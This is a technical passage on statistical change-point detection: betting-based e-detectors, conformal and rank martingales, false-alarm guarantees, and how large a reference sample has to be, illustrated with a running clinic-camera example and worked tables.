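Some evaluations accept alarms on both sides of the change. *Time Series Change Point Detection with Gaussian Processes* (2026) counts any alarm in a window around the true change as correct. For a live monitor, this credits lucky alarms, because an alarm at photograph 995 can't be a response to a camera that the clinic first used at photograph 1,000. The rule makes more sense when the recorded date of the change is uncertain, or when an analyst looks back over stored data. *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (2026) allows a margin of five software revisions, which most of the surveyed practitioners considered reasonable. They disagreed about whether a missed change and a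 false alert are equally bad, as the standard F1 score assumes. Several objected that Mozilla's existing method misses about 42% of real changes to avoid false alerts.

Reporting the components separately avoids having to settle that question. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the delay, the number of alarms before the change and the number of excess alarms in separate columns. A more sensitive setting detected changes earlier but produced many more alarms of both kinds, which would not have appeared in a table of delays alone.

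*Empirical Transfer Operators and Finite-Sample Change Detection for Noisy Expanding Interval Maps* (2026) also separates two false-alarm rates that are often confused in papers. The pointwise rate is the share of windows that give a false alarm, and the family-wise rate is the chance that a run contains at least one. With 200 windows per run and a pointwise rate of 1%, 87% of runs contain a false alarm if the alarms are independent, but the figure could be as low as 1% if they come in long unbroken series. The clinic's staff would notice the difference because they respond once to each series of alarms.

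## False-alarm guarantees from betting

Setting the threshold by simulation takes a lot of computation when the detector keeps relearning its score. Newer methods set the threshold with a formula and let the score change at any time. They treat the evidence as the wealth of a gambler who bets that something has changed, in a game that is fair as long as nothing has.

### Wealth as evidence

The gambler starts with one unit of money and chooses a stake $\lambda_t$ before photograph $t$ arrives. The photograph then pays a return $r_t$, which is positive if the photograph looks like a change and negative if it doesn't, and the wealth becomes

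$$E_t=E_{t-1}\,(1+\lambda_t r_t),\qquad E_0=1 .$$

The stake must be small enough that the wealth never falls below zero. The game is fair if, while nothing has changed, the mean return given all earlier photographs is at most zero. No strategy then makes money on average, even one that uses past results to decide when to stop. An *e-process* is any nonnegative process whose expected value at every stopping time is at most 1 when there is no change. One example is the product of CUSUM's likelihood ratios, $L_1L_2\cdots L_n$. It is the wealth from betting at a stake of 1 with return $L_t-1$, which has mean zero under $f_0$.

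High wealth is therefore evidence of a change. Suppose the gambler quits on reaching $1/\alpha$. If there is no change, the average wealth on quitting is at most 1. It is also at least $1/\alpha$ times the chance of reaching $1/\alpha$, so that chance is at most $\alpha$. This is Ville's inequality, and it holds however long the game runs.

A single game works badly if the change comes late. If the gambler bets with likelihood ratios, the logarithm of the wealth is the sum of the increments with no floor at zero, so it falls during a long period before the change. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) gives a betting version of CUSUM's floor by starting a new game with a fresh unit of money at every photograph.

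### The ARL proof

After $t$ photographs, $t$ units have entered the games. An *e-detector* is a nonnegative process $M_t$ that, without a change, never has a higher expected value than the money that has gone in:

$$\mathbb{E}_\infty[M_\tau]\le\mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau]\quad\text{for every stopping time }\tau .$$

Raise the alarm at the first time $T$ when $M_t\ge1/\alpha$. If the monitor has a positive chance of never raising one, the ARL is infinite. Otherwise $M_T$ is at least $1/\alpha$ in every run, so

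$$\frac1\alpha\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\infty[M_T]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\infty[T]=\mathrm{ARL}.$$

The proof requires a fair game and nothing else. The photographs need not be independent or follow a known distribution.

Write $E_t^{(j)}$ for the wealth at time $t$ of the game that started at photograph $j$. The Shiryaev–Roberts form of the e-detector adds up the wealth of all the games, and the CUSUM form takes the largest:

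$$M_t^{\mathrm{SR}}=\sum_{j=1}^{t}E_t^{(j)},\qquad M_t^{\mathrm{CU}}=\max_{1\le j\le t}E_t^{(j)} .$$

The sum is an e-detector. The photographs before $j$ determine whether game $j$ starts before the stopping time $\tau$, and if it does, its expected wealth at $\tau$ given those photographs is at most 1. The expected sum at $\tau$ is therefore at most the expected number of games started, which is $\mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau]$. The largest wealth never exceeds the sum, so it is also an e-detector.

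If all the games place the same bet on each photograph, one number is enough to update each form:

$$M_t^{\mathrm{SR}}=(1+M_{t-1}^{\mathrm{SR}})(1+\lambda_t r_t),\qquad M_t^{\mathrm{CU}}=\max\{1,M_{t-1}^{\mathrm{CU}}\}\,(1+\lambda_t r_t),$$

with both starting at zero. The logarithm of the second formula is Page's recursion, with the floor applied to the previous value. Here are five steps with invented returns and a stake of 1:

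| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Wealth multiplier | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| CUSUM form | 0.80 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 2.31 | 3.23 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts form | 0.80 | 2.52 | 3.87 | 7.31 | 11.63 |

After photograph 5, the games that started at photographs 1 to 5 have wealth 2.59, 3.23, 2.31, 2.10 and 1.40. The CUSUM form uses the largest of these, 3.23, so its estimate of when the change happened is photograph 2. A threshold of 10 guarantees an ARL of at least 10. At that threshold, the sum of the five values, 11.63, raises an alarm at photograph 5, but the maximum does not.

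At the same threshold, the sum raises an alarm no later than the maximum, and both have the same false-alarm guarantee. Shin and colleagues give the example of a gambler who never bets. The wealth in every game then stays at 1, so the sum equals $t$ and reaches 10 at photograph 10, while the maximum never reaches it. They recommend the sum when the user can't simulate a better threshold for the maximum. In the running example with a threshold of 1,000, the maximum (the CUSUM form) has a true ARL of about 6,400, and the sum's is about 1,800 by the usual overshoot correction.

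Shin and colleagues' main example is the winning or losing margin in each game played by the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. No standard distribution fits these margins well, and their variance changes from season to season. They defined "no change" as an average margin of at most −1 point and assumed that no margin exceeds 80. They set the threshold at 1,000, which guarantees an average of at least 1,000 games, or more than ten regular seasons, before a false alarm. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team.

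An average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, because averaging preserves the inequality in the definition. A user who can't choose between two betting strategies can therefore run both, average their wealth and keep the same threshold.

### When the pre-change mean is missing

Shin and colleagues could simply declare which average margin counted as normal. The clinic wants the gambler to learn what to bet on, for instance by training a classifier on recent photographs. If $f_t$ is the score function that the gambler picks for photograph $t$, the natural return is

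$$r_t=f_t(X_t)-\mathbb{E}_\infty[f_t(X)],$$

the score minus its mean with the old camera. Nobody can know that mean for a function that the gambler invents on the day. If a second stream from the old camera were still running, the return could be $f_t(X_t)-f_t(Y_t)$, where $Y_t$ is that camera's latest photograph, and its mean would be zero without a change. But a clinic that has replaced its camera has no such stream.

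Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, take the mean from a calibration set instead, a sample $Z_1,\dots,Z_m$ of pre-change data. Their *asymptotic e-detector* uses the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion with the return

$$r_{m,t}=f_t(X_t)-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}f_t(Z_i).$$

The detector reuses the same calibration set at every step. The gambler may use all the earlier photographs in the stream to choose $f_t$, but never the calibration set. Otherwise, the easiest way to win would be to pick a function that happens to score low on that set.

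The proof of ARL control follows the error in the mean. Let $\delta_t$ be the true pre-change mean of $f_t$ minus the calibration average. Without a change, the wealth grows in one step by

$$M_{m,t}-M_{m,t-1}=1+\lambda_t\delta_t(1+M_{m,t-1})+\xi_t,$$

where $\xi_t$ is noise with mean zero given the past. Adding up to the alarm and taking averages removes the noise, which leaves $\mathbb{E}_\infty[M_{m,T}]$ equal to the ARL plus the accumulated error terms. Before the alarm, the wealth is below $1/\alpha$, so each error term is at most $\lambda_t(1+1/\alpha)|\delta_t|$. Zhou and colleagues assume that the gambler picks from a family of functions whose calibration averages all converge to their true means together as $m$ grows. They also assume that extremely long runs contribute little to the mean run length. The total error then goes to zero, and the limit of the ARL is at least $1/\alpha$.

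This theorem gives no minimum value for $m$. For $1/\alpha=1{,}000$ and a stake of 0.5, the error term in the proof can be as large as $500|\delta_t|$ per step. Keeping it below 0.1 requires a calibration average accurate to 0.0002. If the score's standard deviation is 0.22, that takes more than a million calibration examples.

Simulations suggest that far fewer examples are enough. Zhou and colleagues tried sets of 10, 30, 100 and 1,000 examples, with a fixed score and with one that a classifier relearned continually. The ARL was above its target in every case except with 10 examples and a target of 10,000. They used 30 examples in all their later experiments.

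Even if the ARL averaged over calibration sets is above its target, some sets can lead to early false alarms. With a fixed score like the one in the simulation, whose standard deviation was 0.22, the average of 30 examples is typically off by 0.04. If it comes out 0.04 too low, the wealth grows by about 1.4% per score when nothing has changed, and a monitor with a threshold of 10,000 raises a false alarm after three or four hundred scores. If it comes out 0.04 too high, a false alarm takes far longer than 10,000 scores. These very long runs dominate the mean, which probably explains why the simulated ARL for fixed scores was far above the target. At a threshold of 300, close to what the experiments used, the run times with 30 examples were distributed similarly to those of a detector given the exact mean.

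### Learning what to bet on

At each step, the gamblers in these experiments estimate when the change happened, label the earlier data "before" and the later data "after", and train a logistic regression to tell the two apart. Its output on the next observation is the score. The gamblers differ in the features they use:

- The *embedding* gambler uses a pretrained network's embedding of each text or image.
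- The *sparse autoencoder* gambler first converts the embedding into 32 features, of which only three are active at a time.
- The *concept* gambler has a language model propose yes-or-no questions about the data and answer them for every observation.
- The *ensemble* averages the wealth of the embedding and concept gamblers.

Zhou and colleagues compared these with monitors whose scores never change, including one that uses a written description of the true shift. The first three streams in the table have an artificial change. The fourth consists of clinical notes that an AI scribe drafted from medical consultations, together with the clinicians' corrections. Its change is real, an update to the scribe's model in February 2026.

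| Stream | What changed | Fastest |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Share mentioning ambiance rose from 52% to 88% | Concept, then ensemble |
| Bird photographs | Share with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64% | Ensemble, then concept |
| Bird photographs | Share with white crowns rose from 30% to 95% | Ensemble, then concept |
| AI scribe notes | Vendor updated the model | Ensemble and embedding |

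On the restaurant reviews, the language model soon proposed the right question, whether the review mentions ambiance, and the concept gambler detected the shift only slightly later than a monitor that had the shift's true direction. The monitor with the written description was surprisingly slow, because a sentence about ambiance gave a poor direction in the embedding space. It did better on the yellow bills, where it was about as fast as the embedding and autoencoder gamblers. On the white crowns, all the learning gamblers were much faster than the fixed monitors.

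The scribe update changed the whole structure of the notes, and embeddings respond to such a broad change faster than a few yes-or-no questions do. The questions still helped explain the alarm. The answers showed that clinicians were now removing unnecessary material from the drafts less often, which agreed with reports from the rheumatologists who used the scribe.

These tests cover only early changes. On the reviews and birds, the change came after 50 observations, and the gamblers placed no bets on the first 30. On the notes, it came after 100, and they placed no bets on the first 75. The concept and ensemble results average only 30 streams each. For the reviews and birds, Zhou and colleagues also ran the detectors that don't use a language model on 100 unchanged streams, and the ARLs were consistent with their targets or above them. They did not run the concept gambler on unchanged streams,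 but argue that the same guarantee covers it because the language model chooses only the features. The language model cost about \$2 for a typical stream of reviews and \$14 for one of notes.

### A false alarm eventually, or perhaps never

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) point out in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that a finite ARL makes an eventual false alarm certain, because a monitor with any chance of running forever has an infinite mean run time. A clinic that checks a few photographs after each alarm can accept one false alarm a year. If an alarm means withdrawing the classifier, limiting the probability of ever having a false alarm may be worth a longer detection delay.

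In the betting picture, the two guarantees differ in how much money enters the games. Give the game that starts at photograph $k$ an initial stake of $w_k$ instead of 1, and raise the alarm when the total wealth reaches $b$. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that

$$P_\infty(T<\infty)\le\frac{\sum_k w_k}{b},\qquad \mathrm{ARL}\ge\frac{b}{\max_k w_k}.$$

If every game starts with a fresh unit, the sum of the stakes is infinite, so only the second bound is informative. If all the games share a single unit, the total wealth is at most that of one fair game, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

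The price is that games that start late begin with very little money. A monitor in the running example could divide the unit according to the formula

$$w_k=\ln2\left(\frac1{\ln(k+1)}-\frac1{\ln(k+2)}\right),$$

which adds up to 1 and shrinks only slightly faster than $1/k$. Suppose the gambler bets on the correct shift of 1 and the limit on the anytime false-alarm probability is 5%, so that the threshold is 20. The game that starts with the new camera must then earn $\ln(20/w_k)$ in log-wealth, at half a unit per photograph:

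| Photographs before the change | Starting money | Log-wealth to earn | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1/860 | 9.8 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1/69,000 | 14.1 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 1/1,220,000 | 17.0 | 34 |

A CUSUM with a guaranteed ARL of 1,000 detects the same change after about 14 photographs, whenever it comes.

No detector with a false-alarm probability of at most $\alpha$ can avoid this growth in delay. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, prove this by dividing time into windows. Suppose a monitor should detect any change within $d$ photographs, and take $N$ successive windows of that length. Without a change, the probabilities that the first alarm falls in each window add up to at most $\alpha$, so at least one window has a probability of at most $\alpha/N$. If the camera changes just before that window, the monitor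 has $d$ photographs to gather enough evidence for a false-alarm probability of $\alpha/N$. That takes about $\ln(N/\alpha)$ of log-evidence, so $d$ must be at least roughly $\ln(N/\alpha)/D(f_1\|f_0)$. The delay therefore grows at least with the logarithm of the time before the change, even if the designer knows both distributions.

### The restarting portfolio

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, October 2026) presents a detector whose delay grows at this logarithmic rate when $f_1$ is unknown. The detector ranks each new score against a fixed reference sample. If nothing has changed, the share of reference scores at or below the new one averages about one half, and the gambler bets that it will be higher or lower than that. The gambler pays a tax proportional to the size of each bet, which covers the error from using a finite reference sample.

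An earlier detector ran this game once, from the first score, and learned its bets as it went. Before the change, a gambler who always makes the same bet keeps paying the tax, and must earn the money back afterwards. Liu and colleagues prove that such a gambler's detection delay grows linearly with the time before the change. The earlier detector limits the loss by cancelling small bets and not betting during a warm-up period, but its user has to choose both settings without knowing when a change will come.

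Liu and colleagues treat the bets as investments in three assets. Cash keeps its value, the "up" asset gains when scores rank high, and the "down" asset gains when they rank low. They invest with Thomas Cover's *universal portfolio* (1991), which averages all fixed mixtures of the assets and gives more weight to those that would have earned more so far. After $n$ scores, its log-wealth is within $\ln(2n+1)$ of the best fixed mixture in hindsight. They start a new universal portfolio at every score and give it a share $w_k$ of one unit of starting wealth, with $w_k$ from the formula above. Each share stays in cash until its portfolio starts, so the portfolio that starts when the distribution changes has lost nothing on earlier bets. The user chooses only the limit on false alarms and the confidence level for the reference sample.

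If the reference sample is within its error allowance, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\alpha$. If the sample exceeds that allowance with probability $\delta$, the overall bound is $\alpha+(1-\alpha)\delta$, or 9.75% when both are 5%.

In simulations with 1,000 reference scores and a shift of one standard deviation, the earlier detector's median delay rose from 24 scores when the change was immediate to 216 when it came after 4,000 unchanged scores. The restarting portfolio needed two to four extra scores each time the wait before the change grew by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. After 4,000 unchanged scores, it detected 90% of the changes within 72 scores, compared with 245 for the earlier detector.

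The gap was similar on photographs. The stream switched from clean images to heavily corrupted ones, and the score measured an image classifier's uncertainty. When the change came after 8,000 clean images, the median delay was 51 images for the restarting portfolio and 245 for the earlier detector. The portfolio detected 82% of the changes within 100 images, while the earlier detector detected none. The earlier detector was faster only when the change came after 125 images, because its warm-up period had kept it from losing money before then.

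The bets can detect only a change in the average rank. If the new camera halved the standard deviation of the scores but left the mean unchanged, the average rank would still be one half, and no fixed bet would make money. The computation also grows roughly with the square of the number of scores, even with Liu and colleagues' fast algorithm.

### Detecting a change without a reference sample

Some betting methods don't need a reference sample. *Conformal* detectors rank each score among all the scores so far, including the new one, and break ties at random. If nothing has changed, the newest score is equally likely to take any position, so adding a random fraction to its rank (counted from 0) and dividing by the number of scores gives a value that is uniform between 0 and 1, whatever $f_0$ is. These values are also independent, so a gambler can bet at fair odds that they follow some other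 distribution. After a change, the new scores also enter the ranking, so they gradually come to look typical.

Earlier conformal detectors could be slow to detect a change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas construct an example in which a single-game detector that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm has a delay proportional to the time before the change. In another, the older conformal CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts detectors have a delay on the order of the square root of the ARL. For an ARL of 10,000, the square root is 100, while the natural logarithm is about 9.

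Their own version restarts the games at every score and learns which ranks to bet on. It builds a histogram of the ranks in the latest finished block of scores, then reorders the positions so that the most frequent count as highest. After a change, the reordered ranks tend to be high, so the gambler spreads money over a fixed list of bets on high ranks. Since the reordering depends only on earlier ranks, the next rank is still uniform if nothing has changed. For changes that come late enough, the delay is approximately $\ln\mathrm{ARL}/D(f_1\|f_0)$ under ARL control. With a limit on the anytime false-alarm probability, it is approximately the logarithm of the time before the change, divided by the same divergence. Both rates match the lower bounds.

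The simulations cover only a simpler version with a fixed bet. For a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, its median delay at the latest change dates was about 1/350 of the single-game detector's. With the anytime false-alarm probability limited to 10%, it raised a false alarm in only 1 of 1,000 unchanged streams of 2,000 scores, compared with 8 for the single-game detector.

Saha and Ramdas take another approach. For every distribution $R$ that might describe the whole stream, they run a Shiryaev–Roberts sum of games that are fair if $R$ is correct, and raise the alarm when even the smallest sum reaches the threshold:

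$$D_t=\inf_{R}\sum_{s=1}^{t}M^{R}_{s:t},\qquad T=\inf\{t:D_t\ge A\}.$$

Here $M^R_{s:t}$ is the wealth at time $t$ in the game against $R$ that started at time $s$. An alarm therefore means that no single distribution explains all the data. The ARL is at least $A$ because the smallest sum over $R$ is never larger than the sum for the true distribution, which is an e-detector.

For scores with a known standard deviation $\sigma$ and an unknown mean, the candidates are the possible means $\theta$. The wealth of a game over $n$ scores with average $\bar X$ is

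$$M^{\theta}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2\sigma^2n}}\exp\left\{\frac{\rho^2n^2(\bar X-\theta)^2}{2(1+\rho^2\sigma^2n)}\right\},$$

where the user sets $\rho$ in advance. The wealth is large if the average is far from $\theta$ in either direction, so the monitor doesn't need to be told whether the scores will rise or fall. In their simulations, the mean changed after 500 scores, $\sigma$ and $\rho$ were 1, and the threshold was 1,000. The table compares the average delays with those of an older method that restarts confidence intervals at every score, and with $\ln 1000$ divided by the KL divergence.

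| Shift in the mean | $\ln 1000/D$ | New detector | Restarted intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 17.3 | 28.5 |
| 1.25 | 8.8 | 11.3 | 16.3 |
| 1.5 | 6.1 | 8.1 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 6.3 |

For a shift of 1, a CUSUM with both distributions known and the same guaranteed ARL takes about 14 scores to detect the change, so not knowing either mean adds only about three scores to the delay. However, the monitor had 500 scores from before the change to learn from, and the correct standard deviation. The computation per score also grows with the length of the stream, because every game stays active.

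Without a reference sample, a monitor can easily miss a change that comes early. The games that start at the change show that the old distribution no longer fits, but the new distribution fits those scores perfectly. Only the scores from before the change can rule it out as an explanation of the whole stream. Saha and Ramdas prove that if the anytime false-alarm probability is at most $\alpha$ and the change comes after $n$ scores, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most

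$$\frac{n\,D(f_0\|f_1)+\ln2}{\ln(1/\alpha)} .$$

In the running example with $\alpha=0.1\%$, a clinic that changes its camera after five photographs has at most a 46% chance of ever getting an alarm. After so few old photographs, the stream is hard to distinguish from that of a clinic that has always used the new camera. A stored sample from the old camera removes this difficulty, because the monitor no longer relies on the first few photographs in the stream to represent the old camera.

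## How many reference samples are enough

A monitor that reuses a stored sample repeats the sample's error in every increment, so the sample's size limits how well the clinic knows its false-alarm rate and how small a change it can detect.

### The same error in every increment

Suppose the clinic in the running example doesn't know the mean of the old scores, which is 0, and estimates it by the average $\hat\mu$ of $n$ reference scores. The increment becomes $X-\hat\mu-0.5$. The standard error of $\hat\mu$ is $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.1 for 100 scores. Random variation in the scores partly cancels from one photograph to the next, but the error in $\hat\mu$ is the same in every increment, so it never cancels.

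If the reference mean is 0.1 too low, every ordinary photograph looks 0.1 too high. The drift before a change rises from $-0.5$ to $-0.4$, and the ARL at $h=5$ falls from 938 photographs to 415. If the reference mean is 0.1 too high, the ARL rises to 2,260. Siegmund's approximation gives the values for other sample sizes:

| Reference scores | Standard error | ARL, mean one standard error too low | ARL, mean one standard error too high |
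|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 200 | 5,700 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 415 | 2,260 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 620 | 1,450 |
| 1,600 | 0.025 | 760 | 1,160 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 860 | 1,020 |

About one sample in three has a larger error than these. The detection delay is much less sensitive to these errors. With 100 reference scores, the same two errors change the delay from 10.3 photographs to 8.9 or 12.3.

A higher threshold makes the problem worse. A false alarm needs an unlucky run of scores that lifts the sum from zero to $h$. In the running example, the runs that succeed usually gain about half a unit per photograph, just as the sum does after a real change, so they last about $2h$ photographs. An error of $s$ in the reference mean adds $2hs$ to the sum over such a run, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold by $2hs$. Each unit of threshold multiplies the ARL by about $e$, so the error changes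 the ARL by a factor of about $e^{2hs}$. With $s=1/\sqrt n$, keeping this factor below some limit $r$ requires

$$n\;\ge\;\Big(\frac{2h}{\ln r}\Big)^2 .$$

The required sample grows with the square of the threshold $h$, and therefore with the square of the logarithm of the ARL, since $h$ grows like that logarithm. To keep the ARL within a factor of 1.5, the formula gives about 600 scores at $h=5$ and 2,400 at $h=10$. These figures are conservative, since the table shows that 400 scores are nearly enough at $h=5$. With only 100 reference scores at $h=10$, a mean that is one standard error too low cuts the ARL from 141,000 to about 24,000, a factor of six, compared with 2.3 at $h=5$.

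Estimating the standard deviation adds further error. With 100 scores, the estimate's standard error is about 7%, and an estimate 7% too low reduces the ARL at $h=5$ to about 500, even if the mean is exactly right. If consecutive stored photographs have correlated scores, as in the block-bootstrap example, 300 reference scores estimate the mean only as well as 100 independent ones.

### The ARL with the sample actually drawn

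The unconditional ARL averages the conditional ARL over all the samples the clinic might have drawn, so a few clinics with extremely long runs can raise it. With 100 reference scores and $h=5$, the unconditional ARL is about 1,420, but half of all clinics would have an ARL below 938, and one in five would have less than half that.

Correcting the average therefore makes matters worse. Lowering the threshold to about 4.65 would bring the unconditional ARL back to 938, but the typical clinic's ARL would fall to about 660. In *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, Gandy and Kvaløy (2011) found this effect in a CUSUM with a target ARL of 100. With 50 reference scores and no correction, the chance of a conditional ARL below 50 was more than 20%. Even with 1,000 reference scores, the conditional ARL still varied substantially.

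Their remedy is to raise the threshold until a chosen share of reference samples, say 90%, gives at least the target ARL. They estimate the necessary increase with a bootstrap, which treats the reference sample as if it were the true source of scores and observes how far new samples from it go wrong:

1. Estimate the mean, the standard deviation and the whole distribution of the scores from the $n$ reference scores.
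2. Find the threshold that would give the target ARL if these estimates were correct.
3. Draw $n$ scores from the estimated distribution, as an imitation reference sample, and estimate everything again from them.
4. Find the threshold that a clinic with only the imitation sample would choose. Find also the threshold that it would need, given that its stream really follows the distribution from step 1. Record the logarithm of the chosen threshold minus the logarithm of the needed one.
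5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 1,000 times, and find the difference that 90% of the repetitions exceed.
6. Subtract this difference, which is normally negative, from the logarithm of the threshold in step 2.

The published algorithm asks for the 90th percentile in step 5, but the paper's definitions require the 10th.

Gandy and Kvaløy checked the method on 1,000 simulated reference samples of each size. For normal scores and a bootstrap that assumed normality, the adjusted thresholds were high enough for 89.6% of samples of 50 and 89.5% of samples of 500. A bootstrap that redrew the stored scores, without assuming normality, reached 86.8% and 90.4%. It also did well on skewed scores, especially with samples of 500, whereas the version that assumed normality gave too many short ARLs. Using the logarithm of the ARL matters for small samples. With the ARL itself, the supposed 90% intervals were much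 too wide for samples of 50 and covered practically all of them.

The higher threshold costs little delay. If the running example has a known standard deviation, its thresholds need no bootstrap, because the error in the mean has a known distribution:

| Reference scores | Threshold for an ARL of at least 938 in 90% of samples | Delay, shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.34 | 13.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.36 | 11.1 |
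| 10,000 | 5.11 | 10.6 |
| Unlimited | 5.00 | 10.3 |

The delays assume that the reference mean is correct. Even with 100 scores, the guarantee adds fewer than three photographs to the delay. The bootstrap can take a lot of computation, because every repetition needs two thresholds. Gandy and Kvaløy computed each ARL with a fast numerical approximation, which is not available for a detector such as Gong and colleagues' network. Gandy and Kvaløy's method also covers charts that monitor the errors of a regression, so a clinic could first adjust for each patient's age and then guarantee the ARL for a chart of the remaining errors.

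### Charts that keep estimating

A *self-starting* chart needs almost no reference sample, because it updates its estimates with every new score. It compares score $n$ with the mean $\bar X_{n-1}$ and standard deviation $s_{n-1}$ of all the scores before it:

$$W_n=\frac{X_n-\bar X_{n-1}}{s_{n-1}} .$$

If the scores are normal and nothing has changed, $W_n\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$ follows Student's $t$ distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom, so the chart can convert it into a standard normal score. The converted scores are independent, so the classical CUSUM thresholds give exactly the same ARL as when the mean and standard deviation are known.

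Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, use this result to dispute the importance of the conditional ARL. A self-starting chart must collect fresh warm-up scores after every alarm, so each warm-up sample serves for only one run. The average over many runs is then the unconditional ARL, which equals its target. The conditional ARL matters when the same sample is reused for run after run. Their argument is sound for a factory that takes new warm-up measurements each time, but it does not apply to a clinic that keeps one stored sample for a year. They also say that a chart with fixed estimates needs many hundreds of readings before the usual thresholds are reliable.

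The exact result holds only when the scores are normally distributed. For other distributions, Conover, Tercero-Gómez and Cordero-Franco (2019), in *An Approach to Statistical Process Control*, rank each new score among all the scores so far, subtract 0.5 from the rank, divide by the number of scores so far, and convert the result into a normal score. The transformed scores are independent and approximately standard normal, so a standard table of thresholds applies. With an allowance of 0.5, the threshold is 4.389 for an ARL of 500 and 5.071 for an ARL of 1,000, close to the 5.06 in the running example.

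Such a chart can raise an alarm early. With a threshold of 4.095, eight scores are enough if each is lower than all those before it. But if the chart misses a small change, the change soon starts to look normal, as it does with conformal detectors.

### Paying for the error in a fixed sample

A fixed sample avoids that problem, and betting can give it a false-alarm guarantee for any distribution. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) does this with the *conditional conformal test martingale*, the detector that Liu and colleagues' restarting portfolio improved on. Like that portfolio, it bets on whether the share $\hat p_t$ of reference scores at or below each new score will be above or below its usual average of one half.

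With a finite sample, the average share for ordinary photographs is typically off by $1/\sqrt{12n}$, which is 0.029 for 100 scores. A gambler who learns the direction of this error can make money from it even when the distribution has not changed. For an error of this size, the best bet increases the log-wealth by about $1/(2n)$ per photograph. Ignoring any wealth lost while learning the direction, the wealth reaches the usual threshold of 20 after about $6n$ photographs, or 600 for a sample of 100. In simulations by Shaer and colleagues, this naive detector exceeded its 5% limit on false alarms, and did so by the most when the reference sample was small.

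Their solution is a penalty on each bet $\eta$, the tax that the restarting portfolio kept. Apart from a scaling constant that keeps the wealth positive, each score multiplies the wealth by

$$1+\eta\,(\hat p_t-\tfrac12)-|\eta|\,\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the reference sample's cumulative distribution is within $\epsilon$ of the true one at every point with probability at least $1-\delta$. When it is, the average share of an ordinary score differs from one half by at most $\epsilon$, so the penalty cancels any gain the gambler could make from the error, and the limit $\alpha$ on false alarms holds.

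The penalty can also mask small real changes. If the new camera shifts the mean of normally distributed scores by $\mu$ standard deviations, the average share becomes $\Phi(\mu/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The gambler profits on average only if this share differs from one half by more than $\epsilon$. With 1,000 reference scores and $\delta=5\%$, $\epsilon$ is about 0.043, so the monitor can't reliably detect shifts below roughly 0.15 standard deviations. With 100 scores, $\epsilon$ is 0.136 and the limit is near 0.5. Running the monitor for longer doesn't help with shifts below the limit, because every bet loses money on average. Detecting a small shift of $\mu$ requires more than about $23/\mu^2$ reference scores.

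A small reference sample also slows the detection of larger shifts. The bound on the delay grows with $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the average share's distance from one half minus the penalty. For a shift of 1, $\Delta$ is 0.217 with 1,000 reference scores and 0.124 with 100, so the delay bound is about three times as long with 100.

Part of this loss is avoidable. For this bet, the penalty only has to cover the error in the average share, which for continuous scores is at most 0.018 in 95% of samples of 1,000. The inequality covers the largest error at any point of the distribution, so the penalty is more than twice as large as necessary.

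Shaer and colleagues tested the method on photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, using a classifier's uncertainty as the score. With at least 500 reference scores, the method detected the corruptions faster than an ordinary conformal detector, which adds each new score to its reference. With 100, it was no longer faster, and for the subtlest group of corruptions it missed 9 of 150 changes in streams of 37,500 images, while the ordinary detector missed 4.

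### The exact odds of the next rank

The penalty treats the error in the reference sample as an unknown that might be as bad as the inequality allows. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, instead calculate exactly how the error affects the ranks. The $n$ reference scores divide the number line into $n+1$ gaps, and the rank of a new score is the number of the gap it falls into. If nothing has changed and $N_j$ earlier stream scores fell into gap $j$, then

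$$P(\text{next rank}=j\mid\text{earlier ranks})=\frac{1+N_j}{n+t},$$

where $t$ is the position of the new score in the stream. Kuang and Xia prove this from the distribution of the gap sizes, but a counting argument also works. Before score $t$ arrives, the reference scores and the $t-1$ earlier stream scores together divide the line into $n+t$ small gaps. All the scores come from one distribution, so the new one is equally likely to fall into any of them. The $N_j$ earlier scores inside reference gap $j$ split it into $N_j+1$ small gaps.

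Take four invented reference scores, −0.9, −0.2, 0.4 and 1.1, and the first three scores from the new camera in the running example, 1.4, 0.7 and 2.1. Two of these lie above 1.1 and one lies between 0.4 and 1.1. For the next score, $n+t=8$:

| Gap | Below −0.9 | −0.9 to −0.2 | −0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.1 | Above 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier scores $N_j$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability without a change | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 2/8 | 3/8 |
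| Gambler's probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Wealth multiplier | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

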